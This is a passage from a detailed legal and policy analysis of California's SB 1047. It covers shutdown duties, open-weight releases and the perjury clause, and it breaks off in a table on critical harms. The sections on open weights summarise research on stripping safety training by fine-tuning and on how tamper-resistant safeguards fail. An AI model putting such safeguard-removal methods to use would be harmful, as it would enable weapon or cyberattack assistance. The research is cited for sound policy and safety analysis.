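Other provisions make sense only if open releases would continue. The California Legislature's February text defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" and set up an advisory committee on the subject. The committee's duties included advising on incentives, such as tax credits, for open-source developers whose models the bill did not cover. The 5 June text required developers who gave others access to a model in a form that allowed fine-tuning to supply enough information for those users to determine whether they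 had crossed the 25% line. The bill also listed the "inadvertent release" of a model's weights as a safety incident, and the word "inadvertent" would be odd if deliberate release were already illegal.

The claim that SB 1047 would have banned open-source releases in general was therefore false of every version of the bill. However, the bill could have effectively banned the open release of certain models. Suppose a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, but only after that person had removed its safeguards. A company might have been able to offer that model lawfully through a website, where it could keep the safeguards in place and watch for abuse, but not to publish the weights.

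Any estimate of how many models would have fit that description is a forecast, and so is the coalition's claim about "phasing out". According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's computing threshold in June 2024 was roughly ten times what any existing model had used, so the phasing out could only have begun with later, larger models.

Lofgren and Eshoo's description was right about the original developer, who had to consider derivatives before release. It was wrong if it meant that the bill restricted the people who make most derivatives. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model below the bill's thresholds and posted the result online did not count as a developer and had no obligations under the bill.

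### What "full shutdown" meant

The duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown hardly changed between February and September. The definition changed a great deal.

| Text | What had to stop | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February to 16 May | A covered model, including all copies and derivatives | On machines held by "a person" |
| 5 June | The same | On machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster; models under certain standard licences excluded |
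| 20 June and 3 July | Training; a covered model; derivatives | Derivatives only if "controlled by a developer"; no limit stated for the model |
| 22 August and enrolled | Training; a covered model; derivatives | Model and derivatives only if "controlled by a developer" |

The February definition of a full shutdown was a problem because it used the words "a person" rather than "developer". It meant stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual, company or association. It defined "developer" separately, and lawyers normally assume that different words have different meanings. Under this definition, a developer had to be able to stop every copy on anybody's computer, which is impossible once the model's weights have been published.

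On a friendlier reading, "a person" meant the developer carrying out the shutdown. The rest of the sentence fits this quite well, because it mentions computers "remotely provided by agreement", and developers often train on rented machines. But the text did not make this explicit, and a company about to spend $100 million would not want to rely on that reading.

The kill-switch claim was a defensible reading of the bill from February until 5 June. CalChamber in April and the AI Alliance in May were both describing its wording at the time. But the shutdown duty did not apply to a developer who could make the positive safety determination or, later, claim the limited duty exemption. A company could have published the weights of a large model that qualified as harmless, even though it could not recall them.

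On 5 June Wiener replaced "a person" with the original developer or a cluster operator. The California Legislature's text of that date also excluded models that people could access under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This is a roundabout description of an open-source licence, which offers the same terms to everyone who downloads the model. According to MultiState, the change addressed a worry that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. CalChamber replied that the exclusion was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The first criticism was reasonable, because ordinary terms of service are not discretionary or negotiated either, so the exclusion could have been read to cover paying customers of a closed model.

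Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced this wording with the three-part definition. According to the committee's analysis, developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself. The analysis said the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models people downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

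The July text is better read as excluding downloaded copies that the developer did not control. The June and July texts put the limit of developer control only on derivatives, so an opponent could argue that the words "a covered model" still included every copy in the world. But the definition of a derivative began with an "unmodified copy of a covered model", so a downloaded copy was a derivative and counted only if the developer controlled it. On 22 August, members settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model".

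In another small change, the definition went from stopping "any" of the three things in the June version to stopping "all" of them in the California Legislature's enrolled text. Under the June wording, a developer who could halt only a training run might have claimed to have the required capability.

The final text did require operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A company running a downloaded model on a very large rented cluster could therefore have had its machines shut down, but anyone running it on their own hardware could not. CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) used the term "kill switch" for this rule on 9 August. A coalition document from CCIA (2024), a technology trade association,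 also criticized a kill switch on 23 August, but described it as the developer's duty. Both quoted a phrase about customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model, though the June amendments had changed "deploy" to "train".

### Fei-Fei Li's article

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, which Fortune published on 6 August 2024, when the bill's 3 July text was current, Li (2024) called the bill well-meaning but predicted serious unintended consequences for the whole country. She wrote that it would most hurt the public sector, academia and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants.

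She argued that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit. Because no developer can predict every possible use, she wrote, developers would pull back and act defensively. She also wrote that the bill would require every model above a certain size to include a kill switch that could stop it at any moment. In her view, developers who feared that the programs they had downloaded and built on "will be deleted" would be slower to write code and collaborate, which would "devastate" the open-source community.

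Li argued that universities would suffer too, because students learn by studying open-weight models and already have far less data and computing than large companies. She called the likely effect a "death knell" for academic AI. She also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and that it set an arbitrary threshold that academic models might one day cross if governments invested more in them. She ended the article by saying that she was not against AI governance and offering to work with Wiener on a better law.

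Li's central claim about open source, that developers could switch off software on other people's machines, was out of date. It had been a fair reading of the bill until 5 June. By August, the shutdown definition covered only those derivatives that a developer controlled, and the committee had publicly denied that such a switch existed seven weeks before Li wrote. The definition's unqualified words "a covered model" gave her some support, but the Legislature removed that support sixteen days after she wrote. Her description was accurate for copies that a developer ran itself, but a company that hosts a model can usually turn it off anyway.

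The word "deleted" had some basis as well. The February text let a court order the deletion of a covered model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Orrick (2024) summarised the July text as allowing orders, in special cases, to modify, shut down or delete models and derivatives "controlled by developers". Such an order could have removed a model from its developer's servers, but not from a student's laptop. The enrolled text no longer mentions deletion, although it lets courts grant injunctions and any other relief they think appropriate.

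The article's argument about academia left out that no publicly released model had yet reached the computing threshold, so the bill did not cover any open-weight model that students could download that summer. It could harm students only later, if companies decided not to publish large models. Li also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing "or" a cost of $100 million, but since 5 June the bill had covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both.

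Her liability argument left out that the bill punished developers for breaching their own duties, and that misuse by a stranger was not in itself a breach. According to Brookings, it is a common misconception that the bill required developers to guarantee the safety of "every possible use."

CalChamber Alert recommended Li's article within three days, and Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended the bill in the same magazine nine days after Li's article, calling it "a positive and reasonable step" (Bengio, 2024). In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Li's objection that people would not build on models which a full shutdown could make inoperative, along with Wiener's answer that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". After the veto,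 Newsom asked Li to lead a group of researchers in proposing new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, which she had not mentioned in her article.

### What a developer owed for other people's versions

Wiener's answer was correct about shutdown and some other duties, but it did not cover the duties that matter most to a developer of open-weight models. The enrolled text limits some clauses, but not others, to derivatives that the developer controlled.

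| Duty | Derivatives it covered |
| --- | --- |
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controlled |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those the developer controlled |
| Report safety incidents | Those the developer controlled |
| Test for the risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | All |
| Take reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model | All |
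| Hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained | All |

The bill required a developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which it defined broadly to include fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, combining it with other software and removing its safeguards. A developer therefore had to consider how a model would behave after someone else had removed its safeguards and connected it to the internet, as well as how it behaved at release.

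SB 1047 would have required developers to anticipate modifications by others, and critics sometimes described this as a duty to prevent them. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that large open-source models would be hard to develop or use in California because of a "requirement to prevent downstream modifications". The closest clause, on security, covered only unsafe modifications and, as of the June amendments, only derivatives that the developer controlled. The claim better fits the February text, which required reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using a model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm.

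The test for release also became easier to meet. In February, a developer had to hold a model back if there was an unreasonable risk that someone "may be able to use" its hazardous capabilities, or those of a derivative. The June amendments changed the test to the risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the final text changed it to the risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable one. The final wording is narrower because almost any powerful model can do harm if a skilled person has free access to its weights, and a developer can bring evidence about whether a model will do so.

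Because of a drafting error, the bill's final definition of a derivative left out cheaply fine-tuned copies. This could have mattered for open-source releases, because removing a model's safeguards costs very little. But a developer could hardly have relied on the omission, since the testing clause mentioned post-training modifications separately.

### Why public weights made these duties harder

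A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs and outputs, suspend abusive customers, and fix a weakness the day someone reports it. All of these can count as safeguards, even if the model itself is not safe.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses those options. Users can run the model without the filters, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or withdraw their copies. The only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. Dmitrii Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* (2024) that stripping the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 30 minutes on a single chip.

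The amended shutdown rule made the decision to release a model's weights more important. As open-source advocates had asked, a developer could comply while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. But the shutdown capability then did nothing to reduce the risk from those copies, so that risk had to be acceptable before the developer published the weights.

Releasing a model's weights might also have meant filing reports for longer. The bill would have required the developer to send the Attorney General an annual statement for as long as the model remained available to the public, and published weights can stay on other websites indefinitely. The developer could have argued that these unmodified copies counted as derivatives it did not control, but the bill's text does not settle whether that is correct.

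### An open-weight model below the thresholds

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38% of the compute threshold. It reported about 30.8 million chip-hours of training on H100s, or roughly $62 million at $2 an hour. Because the model fell below both the compute and cost thresholds for a covered model, the enrolled text would have allowed Meta to release it without a safety protocol, an audit or a shutdown capability.

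SB 1047 also would not have covered people who modified Llama 3.1 405B, unless they continued training it so extensively that the result counted as a new model, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to those who started from a covered model, which Llama 3.1 405B was not.

Even if regulators had later lowered the computing threshold, this model would still have failed the $100 million test at $2 an hour.

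Most later open-weight models also fall far short. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3% of the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, which would cost around $4 million at $2 an hour.

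None of the open-weight models with published training figures appears to meet both thresholds, although many companies publish too little to be sure. xAI's Grok 3 would clearly meet both if the company released its weights. Epoch AI estimated that its training took several times 10^26 operations, which would cost well over $100 million at $2 per chip-hour. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would make Grok 3 open source in about six months.

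### An open-weight model above them

Suppose a company trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour, and wants to publish the weights.

Before training a covered open-source model, a developer would have had to secure its systems, make sure it could stop the training run and any copies of the model it operated, and write a safety protocol that included tests of modified versions. These steps would not have been much harder for an open model than for a closed one.

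After training, the company would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A sensible team would have fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. If even that version offered little help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, the company could have recorded the tests, added reasonable safeguards and published the model. The bill did not require the company to show that nobody could ever misuse it.

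If the modified version is dangerous, the company has to rely on safeguards that other people cannot remove, because the bill left it responsible for a wide range of modifications. Responsibility passed to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 15% of the computing this company used for the original training. Whether the company could publish the model therefore depends on how well such safeguards work.

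### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Researchers were working on this problem while the Legislature debated the bill. In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al.) described a method called TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers so that later fine-tuning fails to restore the dangerous behaviour. The paper reported that the safeguards could survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Some of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047.

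The result turned out to be fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, presented in 2025) tested TAR and another published defence, and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or prompt format, could defeat them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues, 2025) tested "unlearning" methods, which try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning could undo the best of these within 16 steps.

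*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested a different approach, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data so that the model never learned it. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, then attacked them by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

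This finding may not hold for a covered model, for two reasons. First, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and the bill counted access to tools and data as a modification that developers had to assess. Second, the attacks were much smaller than those the bill contemplated. The models had trained on roughly 550 billion tokens, so 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training, compared with 15% in the example above. Few attackers would spend tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning, and reasonable care would not have required a defence against every conceivable one, but the experiment provides little evidence about what such an attacker could do.

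Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge of pathogens appears in a limited set of texts that a developer can leave out. But the ability to carry out a cyberattack is harder to filter out because it comes from ordinary programming skill, which is much of what customers want from a model.

Tamper resistance was still an open problem in 2026. *TamperBench* (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and varied the attacker's settings for each. The most damaging attack was usually fine-tuning a model on prompts designed to get round its refusals.

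OpenAI tested how dangerous a model could become instead of trying to make its safeguards permanent. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The modified model was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

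This is close to the assessment SB 1047 asked for, and it suggests that a careful developer could have published a covered model whose worst modified version posed little extra danger. If a model failed that test, its developer would have struggled to justify publishing it by citing its safeguards, at least with the methods known by 2026. Data filtering might have been enough for a model whose only serious danger was biological.

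### Whether developers would have stopped publishing

The bill would have given the largest developers some reason to keep their models closed. Open and closed releases would both have required audits and a safety protocol, but only an open release would have made a company accountable for its judgment about modifications it would never see. A cautious lawyer might have advised against openly releasing even a model that passed its tests, because nobody knew how a court would judge those tests after a disaster.

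Others would have borne the consequences of that caution. The coalition letter pointed out that researchers use open models to study how AI systems work and make them safer, and that losing access to future ones could slow this research. Lofgren and Eshoo added that the bill would not stop people from publishing models in another state, and that Californians could download them from there.

It is hard to estimate how much of this the bill would have caused, since companies also close their models for other reasons. Meta was the leading American publisher of large open-weight models in 2024. In July 2025, ten months after the veto, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

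## Whether developers faced prison for perjury

Until 19 August 2024, every version of SB 1047 required some companies to certify certain things to the state under penalty of perjury, the crime of lying under oath or in a document that carries the same legal weight. Someone who lied in that certification could have gone to prison. But many critics claimed that a developer could go to prison for failing to foresee how other people would misuse a model, which was false of every version of the bill.

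### How the claim spread

The claim dates from the week Wiener introduced the bill. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post published that week in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that a developer who was "wrong about their model's safety would be guilty of a felony". Ball also warned readers that he was not a lawyer.

Ball's reasoning was mostly good, but he wrongly assumed that a mistaken certification is perjury. The February text asked developers to decide, before training began, whether they could make a positive safety determination. Ball pointed out that a language model will readily write an email asking a water plant's staff to reset their passwords, and that nobody can tell from the request whether it comes from the plant's IT director or a hacker. A developer could easily certify that a model was safe and turn out to be wrong.

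CalChamber was more careful in April. It listed "potentially criminal liability" among the bill's penalties and argued that developers could not be certain enough to sign.

After the Senate passed the bill in May, Ball offered two new pieces of evidence in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*. One was that the Senate Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's effects on the state budget. This is less serious than it sounds, because the Legislature's analysts routinely note the possible costs of more prosecutions and jail time when a bill extends a crime to a new kind of document. The digest of SB 1047 included the phrase "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury", and the California Legislature's *SB 141* (2009), a bill about care workers' timesheets, had a nearly identical line.

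Ball's other evidence was a clause that let the Frontier Model Division propose jury instructions on matters such as the rigour of a developer's safety protocol. He took these to be instructions for perjury trials. The July version of the clause concerned civil lawsuits over breaches of the bill's own duties. The factors Ball quoted suit those lawsuits much better, because the rigour of a protocol helps a jury decide whether a company was careful but has little to do with whether an officer lied.

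The claim reached most founders in June. In an interview with a16z on June 19, Midha made a fairly narrow version of it, saying that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could mean jail for perjury. Two days later, Y Combinator went much further in a letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* reproduces the letter, in which Y Combinator argued that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who abuse a model, since its developers cannot predict every application. It then stated that, because of the perjury penalty, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

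The argument about responsibility is respectable, and many people who supported some regulation of AI shared it. The sentence about jail was wrong. Y Combinator may well have been working from the 5 June version, because the text in print that day was only one day old, but neither version made it a crime to fail to anticipate anything.

Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* said the bill would incarcerate developers who failed to predict how people would use their models. Chamber of Progress wrote that developers would have to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome" and could face perjury charges if they missed one. It quoted an article by Ball comparing this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) records a critic's claim that the Frontier Model Division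 would have "police powers" to jail developers for "thoughtcrime". No version of the bill gave the Division such powers.

### Who had to sign, and what they certified

The 3 July text, which was current for most of the public argument, required developers to submit to the Frontier Model Division each year "a certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. This annual requirement lasted as long as the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in use or available. Developers also had to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model, though that clause did not specify who had to sign.

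The California Legislature's July text listed what the annual certification had to contain:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable", and the result of the developer's own assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
- an account of how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests performed;
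- from 2028, the latest audit report.

The second item seems inconsistent with Y Combinator's description because it required the officer to consider how the company's safeguards might fail. An officer could have complied with the clause by writing that the safeguards might not stop a determined attacker, and this would not have been an admission of a crime.

The word "developer" probably added to the confusion, because it ordinarily means a programmer but in the bill it meant, in practice, a company. Y Combinator wrote of "AI software developers" going to jail. The July clause required a senior officer to sign the annual certification, so a programmer at a large laboratory would not have signed it.

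The spring texts were closer to what critics described.

| Text | What the developer certified under penalty of perjury | Named signatory | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April | The basis for a positive safety determination made before training | None | Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July | Compliance with its duties, including an assessment of remaining risks | Chief technology officer or above | Frontier Model Division |
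| Enrolled | Nothing; it submitted a statement of compliance without the perjury clause | Chief technology officer or above | Attorney General |

CalChamber and Ball had good reason to object to a certification, under penalty of perjury, about a model that did not yet exist. But the determination that required this certification was optional. Companies that did not make the determination had to submit an annual certification, and the California Legislature's April text did not expressly apply the perjury penalty to it. A text from later in the spring did.

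The April text also covered honest mistakes, in the paragraph right after the words "penalty of perjury." A developer that made a "good faith error" in its determination still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

### What perjury means in California

Under *Section 118* of the California Penal Code (2024), a person commits perjury by wilfully making a material statement that they know is false, either under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury. Section 126 sets the sentence at two, three or four years. Perjury is always a felony, according to David P. Shapiro Law, a criminal defence firm, though a judge can grant probation. Since a 2011 sentencing reform, most people convicted of perjury serve their sentences in county jail, so Y Combinator's word "jail" was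 more accurate than "prison".

The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2025), breaks the offence into parts. For a signed certificate, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant:

1. certified the information under penalty of perjury;
2. wilfully stated that it was true while knowing that it was false;
3. made a false statement about something material, meaning roughly that it could affect the decision for which the document was needed;
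4. knew that the penalty of perjury applied;
5. intended to certify falsely;
6. signed the document and delivered it, intending others to take it as true.

Nothing on this list depends on what happens after the officer signs. If any item was missing, a stranger's later misuse of the model could not supply it, however terrible the harm. An officer could also have committed perjury in a statement about a model that never harmed anybody.

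The instruction also requires jurors to acquit a defendant who actually believed the statement, "even if the defendant's belief was mistaken", and bars them from finding a statement false on the testimony of a single witness alone. A prosecutor with only one employee's word against an executive's would therefore have lost, although internal emails or test records could have corroborated the employee's testimony.

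People in California routinely sign documents under penalty of perjury. Esfandi Law Firm, a defence practice, lists driver's licence applications, tax forms and financial disclosures in divorces as examples. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that he certified medical leave forms under penalty of perjury as a normal part of his job, and that a wrong diagnosis did not send him to jail.

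Alexander's example of a doctor signing a leave form is a closer comparison than tax forms and timesheets, where signers mostly report facts they already know. The doctor often has to judge what is wrong with a patient and how long recovery will take, and doctors get both wrong without becoming criminals.

### An honest mistake, a careless signature and a lie

Suppose that the July text had become law, and that a company has trained a covered model.

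In one hypothetical case, a company runs the tests in its protocol, including attempts to get help with making a biological weapon, and the model gives little help. The chief technology officer reads the results, believes them and certifies that the company has complied and that the remaining risk is low. A year later, someone finds a way of prompting the model that the testers missed and uses it in an attack. The officer's assessment was wrong, but it was not perjury because the officer believed it. The company might still have faced a civil suit over its safeguards.

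Carelessness is harder to judge, and neither side discussed it much. Suppose the officer signs the certification without reading anything, and the company has skipped half the tests. The officer does not know the certification is false but can still commit perjury by signing it. Under section 125 of the Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement of something the person knows to be false.

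Whether the officer committed perjury would have depended on what the officer believed. If a trusted deputy had reported that all the tests were finished, the officer would probably have believed it, and a jury would have had to acquit. An officer who never asked and certified full compliance anyway would have faced a real risk of conviction. Section 125 applies only to unqualified statements, so adding "to the best of my knowledge" might have been enough to avoid it. But the Frontier Model Division was going to prescribe the format of the certification, and nobody knows whether its form would have allowed such a phrase.

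The July clause also required the officer to describe the materials they had reviewed. An officer who had reviewed nothing could have admitted it, which would have invited an investigation, or invented a review. Inventing one would have been a lie about the officer's own conduct, which would have been much easier to prove than a false belief about a model.

If the tests had shown the model giving expert help with a pathogen, and the officer had seen the results and certified that they showed nothing of concern, the officer would have committed the crime the clause was aimed at. The false statement would have been material, the officer would have known it was false, and the company's own records would have corroborated this. It would have been perjury on the day the certification reached the state, even if the company had withdrawn the model the next morning.

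### Wiener's reply

*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* reported on 21 June that people had "parroted" the jail argument across the internet. It quoted Wiener's answer that SB 1047 was "not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison". This was too strong, since under the bill's text a person who lied in the certification could have gone to prison, although in practice it might well have sent no one there.

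His open letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and a16z was more exact. He began by complaining that neither firm had sent him detailed proposals for improving the bill, then answered their claims in turn, starting with the claim that developers would go to jail. The other claims were that startups faced new liability, that companies would leave California, and that particular clauses were vague, arbitrary or hostile to open source.

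In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, whether on a tax return or a driver's licence application. Good-faith mistakes, incorrect predictions about a model's performance, and harms that result from a model are not perjury.

All of this agrees with the jury instruction, but the letter left out section 125 and so made a careless signer sound safer than they were. Wiener also wrote that the bill contained no criminal exposure of the kind that founders feared, then acknowledged in the next paragraph that people who intentionally lie to the government could be criminally liable. The two statements are consistent, but quoting only the first could easily give the impression that the bill carried no criminal liability at all.

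Wiener's case against a16z was weaker. The firm had said that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", and Wiener called this misleading because it suggested that startups were covered. Read on its own, the sentence was accurate under the bill's text at the time. A month later, a16z defended the statement but quoted it as referring to "startups and their founders" rather than to model developers. That version is harder to defend because very few startups would have had anything to certify.

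### Whether honest people had reason to worry

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the best case against the perjury clause in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to certify the magnitude of harms that a model might reasonably cause and the chance that their own safeguards would fail. Reasonable experts disagree widely about both. An officer would have to choose which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out something terrible but unlikely.

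Suppose a company hires 40 biologists to test a model. One thinks it could help make a pathogen more dangerous, and the other 39 disagree. The officer sides with the majority and leaves the warning out of the certification. Two years later there is an attack, and a prosecutor finds the dissenting biologist's email in the officer's inbox. The officer was honest and ought to be acquitted, but the decision rests with a jury that knows about the attack. A criminal investigation can also ruin a career even without a conviction.

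California prosecutors have brought perjury cases over omissions. In 1985 a jury convicted Roger Hedgecock, then the mayor of San Diego, of perjury for omitting campaign money from disclosure forms he had signed. The California Supreme Court overturned the perjury convictions in 1990 because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the omissions were material.

The choice of prosecutor could also have mattered. Under the July text, only the Attorney General and, for whistleblower matters, the Labor Commissioner could sue over violations of the bill. But perjury is an ordinary crime, which a county's elected district attorney can usually charge. Brookings mentions a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* similarly argues that authorities could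 decide arbitrarily whether a mistake was honest. They could certainly have investigated a mistake, but to convict, they would have had to persuade all twelve jurors that the officer had lied.

Ng raised a similar worry in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He observed that leading researchers do not agree on which protections against misuse are "appropriate", and asked how developers could declare under penalty of perjury that they had implemented them. This is a fair complaint about a vague duty, but a signer who honestly believes the protections are appropriate does not commit perjury if a court later disagrees.

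Honest officers probably faced little danger. Brookings notes that prosecutors seldom charge perjury, and win convictions even less often, because intent is so hard to prove. Under the July text, "reasonable assurance", the standard the safety protocol had to meet, did not mean full or practical certainty. Senior executives also already sign comparable documents. Under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company certify its financial reports, which include many estimates about the future. Companies still fill these jobs, even though an officer who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

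That comparison also supports another of a16z's predictions. The firm expected lawyers to advise officers to list every possible risk, making the certifications long and uninformative. It cited research on financial disclosures in which analysts made worse decisions once the volume of information passed a certain point. The "risk factors" sections of companies' annual reports make this prediction believable, and it is probably a better guess about the clause's effect than that engineers would abandon AI research. A company that can spend $100 million on computing can afford a lawyer to write cautious certifications, but a list of every possible risk would do little to help a regulator identify a dangerous model.

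One of a16z's arguments was out of date. The firm wrote that software developers had never before had to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". That fits the positive safety determination in the bill's spring version. Under the July text, the initial certification was due no later than 30 days after release, and the annual one applied to models already in use or available.

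The claim that honest people would be guilty of a crime under the clause was false, but the prediction that it would deter them was reasonable if it meant that officers would be more cautious about what they wrote.

### The August amendment and what remained

On 15 August, Wiener announced that civil penalties would replace the criminal penalty for perjury. He maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause and said a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government. Less than two weeks earlier, a16z had urged him to reconsider the provision.

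The annual statement that replaced the certification did not include the words "under penalty of perjury". Section 118 applies only to statements made under oath or under penalty of perjury, so without those words even a knowingly false statement of compliance could not be perjury. The California Legislature's enrolled text also dropped the digest's line about expanding the crime of perjury.

According to Brookings, California's standard civil liability for false statements in documents submitted to the government replaced the perjury penalty, and the bill had its own civil penalties for some violations. The amendment also didn't protect anyone from other criminal laws, so a lie that was part of a fraud might still have been prosecuted.

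Brookings doubts that the change made much practical difference, since perjury convictions are so rare. That is probably right about how many people would have gone to jail, but less clearly right about deterrence, because executives and their lawyers may worry about a felony charge far more than the odds of one would justify. The amendment also gave up a penalty that executives could not pass on to shareholders, since a company with billions of dollars at stake can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

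From 19 August, the bill no longer contained the perjury clause that critics had misread, so even the accurate claim about lying to the state was true only of an earlier version. Some descriptions still repeated that claim, including one by an apparent supporter. California Compute's *SB 1047 Explained*, which defends the bill's requirements as reasonable, says that a knowingly false compliance statement "exposes the signatory to perjury consequences". It also describes a duty of "reasonable care" and says the annual certification goes to the Board of Frontier Models. This description matches no version of the bill, because the reasonable-care standard was added on the same day the perjury clause was removed, and no version sent the certification to the Board.

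When California legislated on frontier AI again in 2025, it used only civil penalties. SB 53 prohibits certain false or misleading statements by developers. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would therefore not cover a statement that an officer honestly believed but had no reasonable basis for, and the company could face a civil penalty for it even though it would not have been perjury under SB 1047.

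## Which harms the bill counted as critical

Officers who signed those certifications would have had to describe the "critical harms" their model might cause. Most of SB 1047's other duties also depended on that phrase, and people gave very different accounts of what the phrase meant.

Some critics said the bill covered nearly every harm. In the June 2024 interview with a16z, Midha said it held developers responsible for "any misuse of their models". That spring, Chamber of Progress wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", a line quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that the limited duty exemption would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

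Others reduced the definition to a dollar amount. After the Senate passed the bill in May, Ng (2024) warned in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that developers might be liable if someone used a model to exceed the bill's definition of harm, "such as causing $500 million in damage". Supporters did the same. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the bill defined hazardous as "half a billion dollars in damage".

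Some critics also thought the harms were imaginary. Midha called AI safety concerns "largely science fiction" in the same interview, and Chamber of Progress wrote of "imagined threats of machines run amok". In July, Ars Technica quoted the technology policy writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calling SB 1047 "fictional-led legislation". Midha and Chamber of Progress therefore each argued both that the bill covered every possible misuse and that it was about things that would never happen.

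### The four kinds of harm

Under SB 1047's enrolled text, a critical harm had to be one of four kinds and to have been "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one.

| Kind of harm | How serious | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
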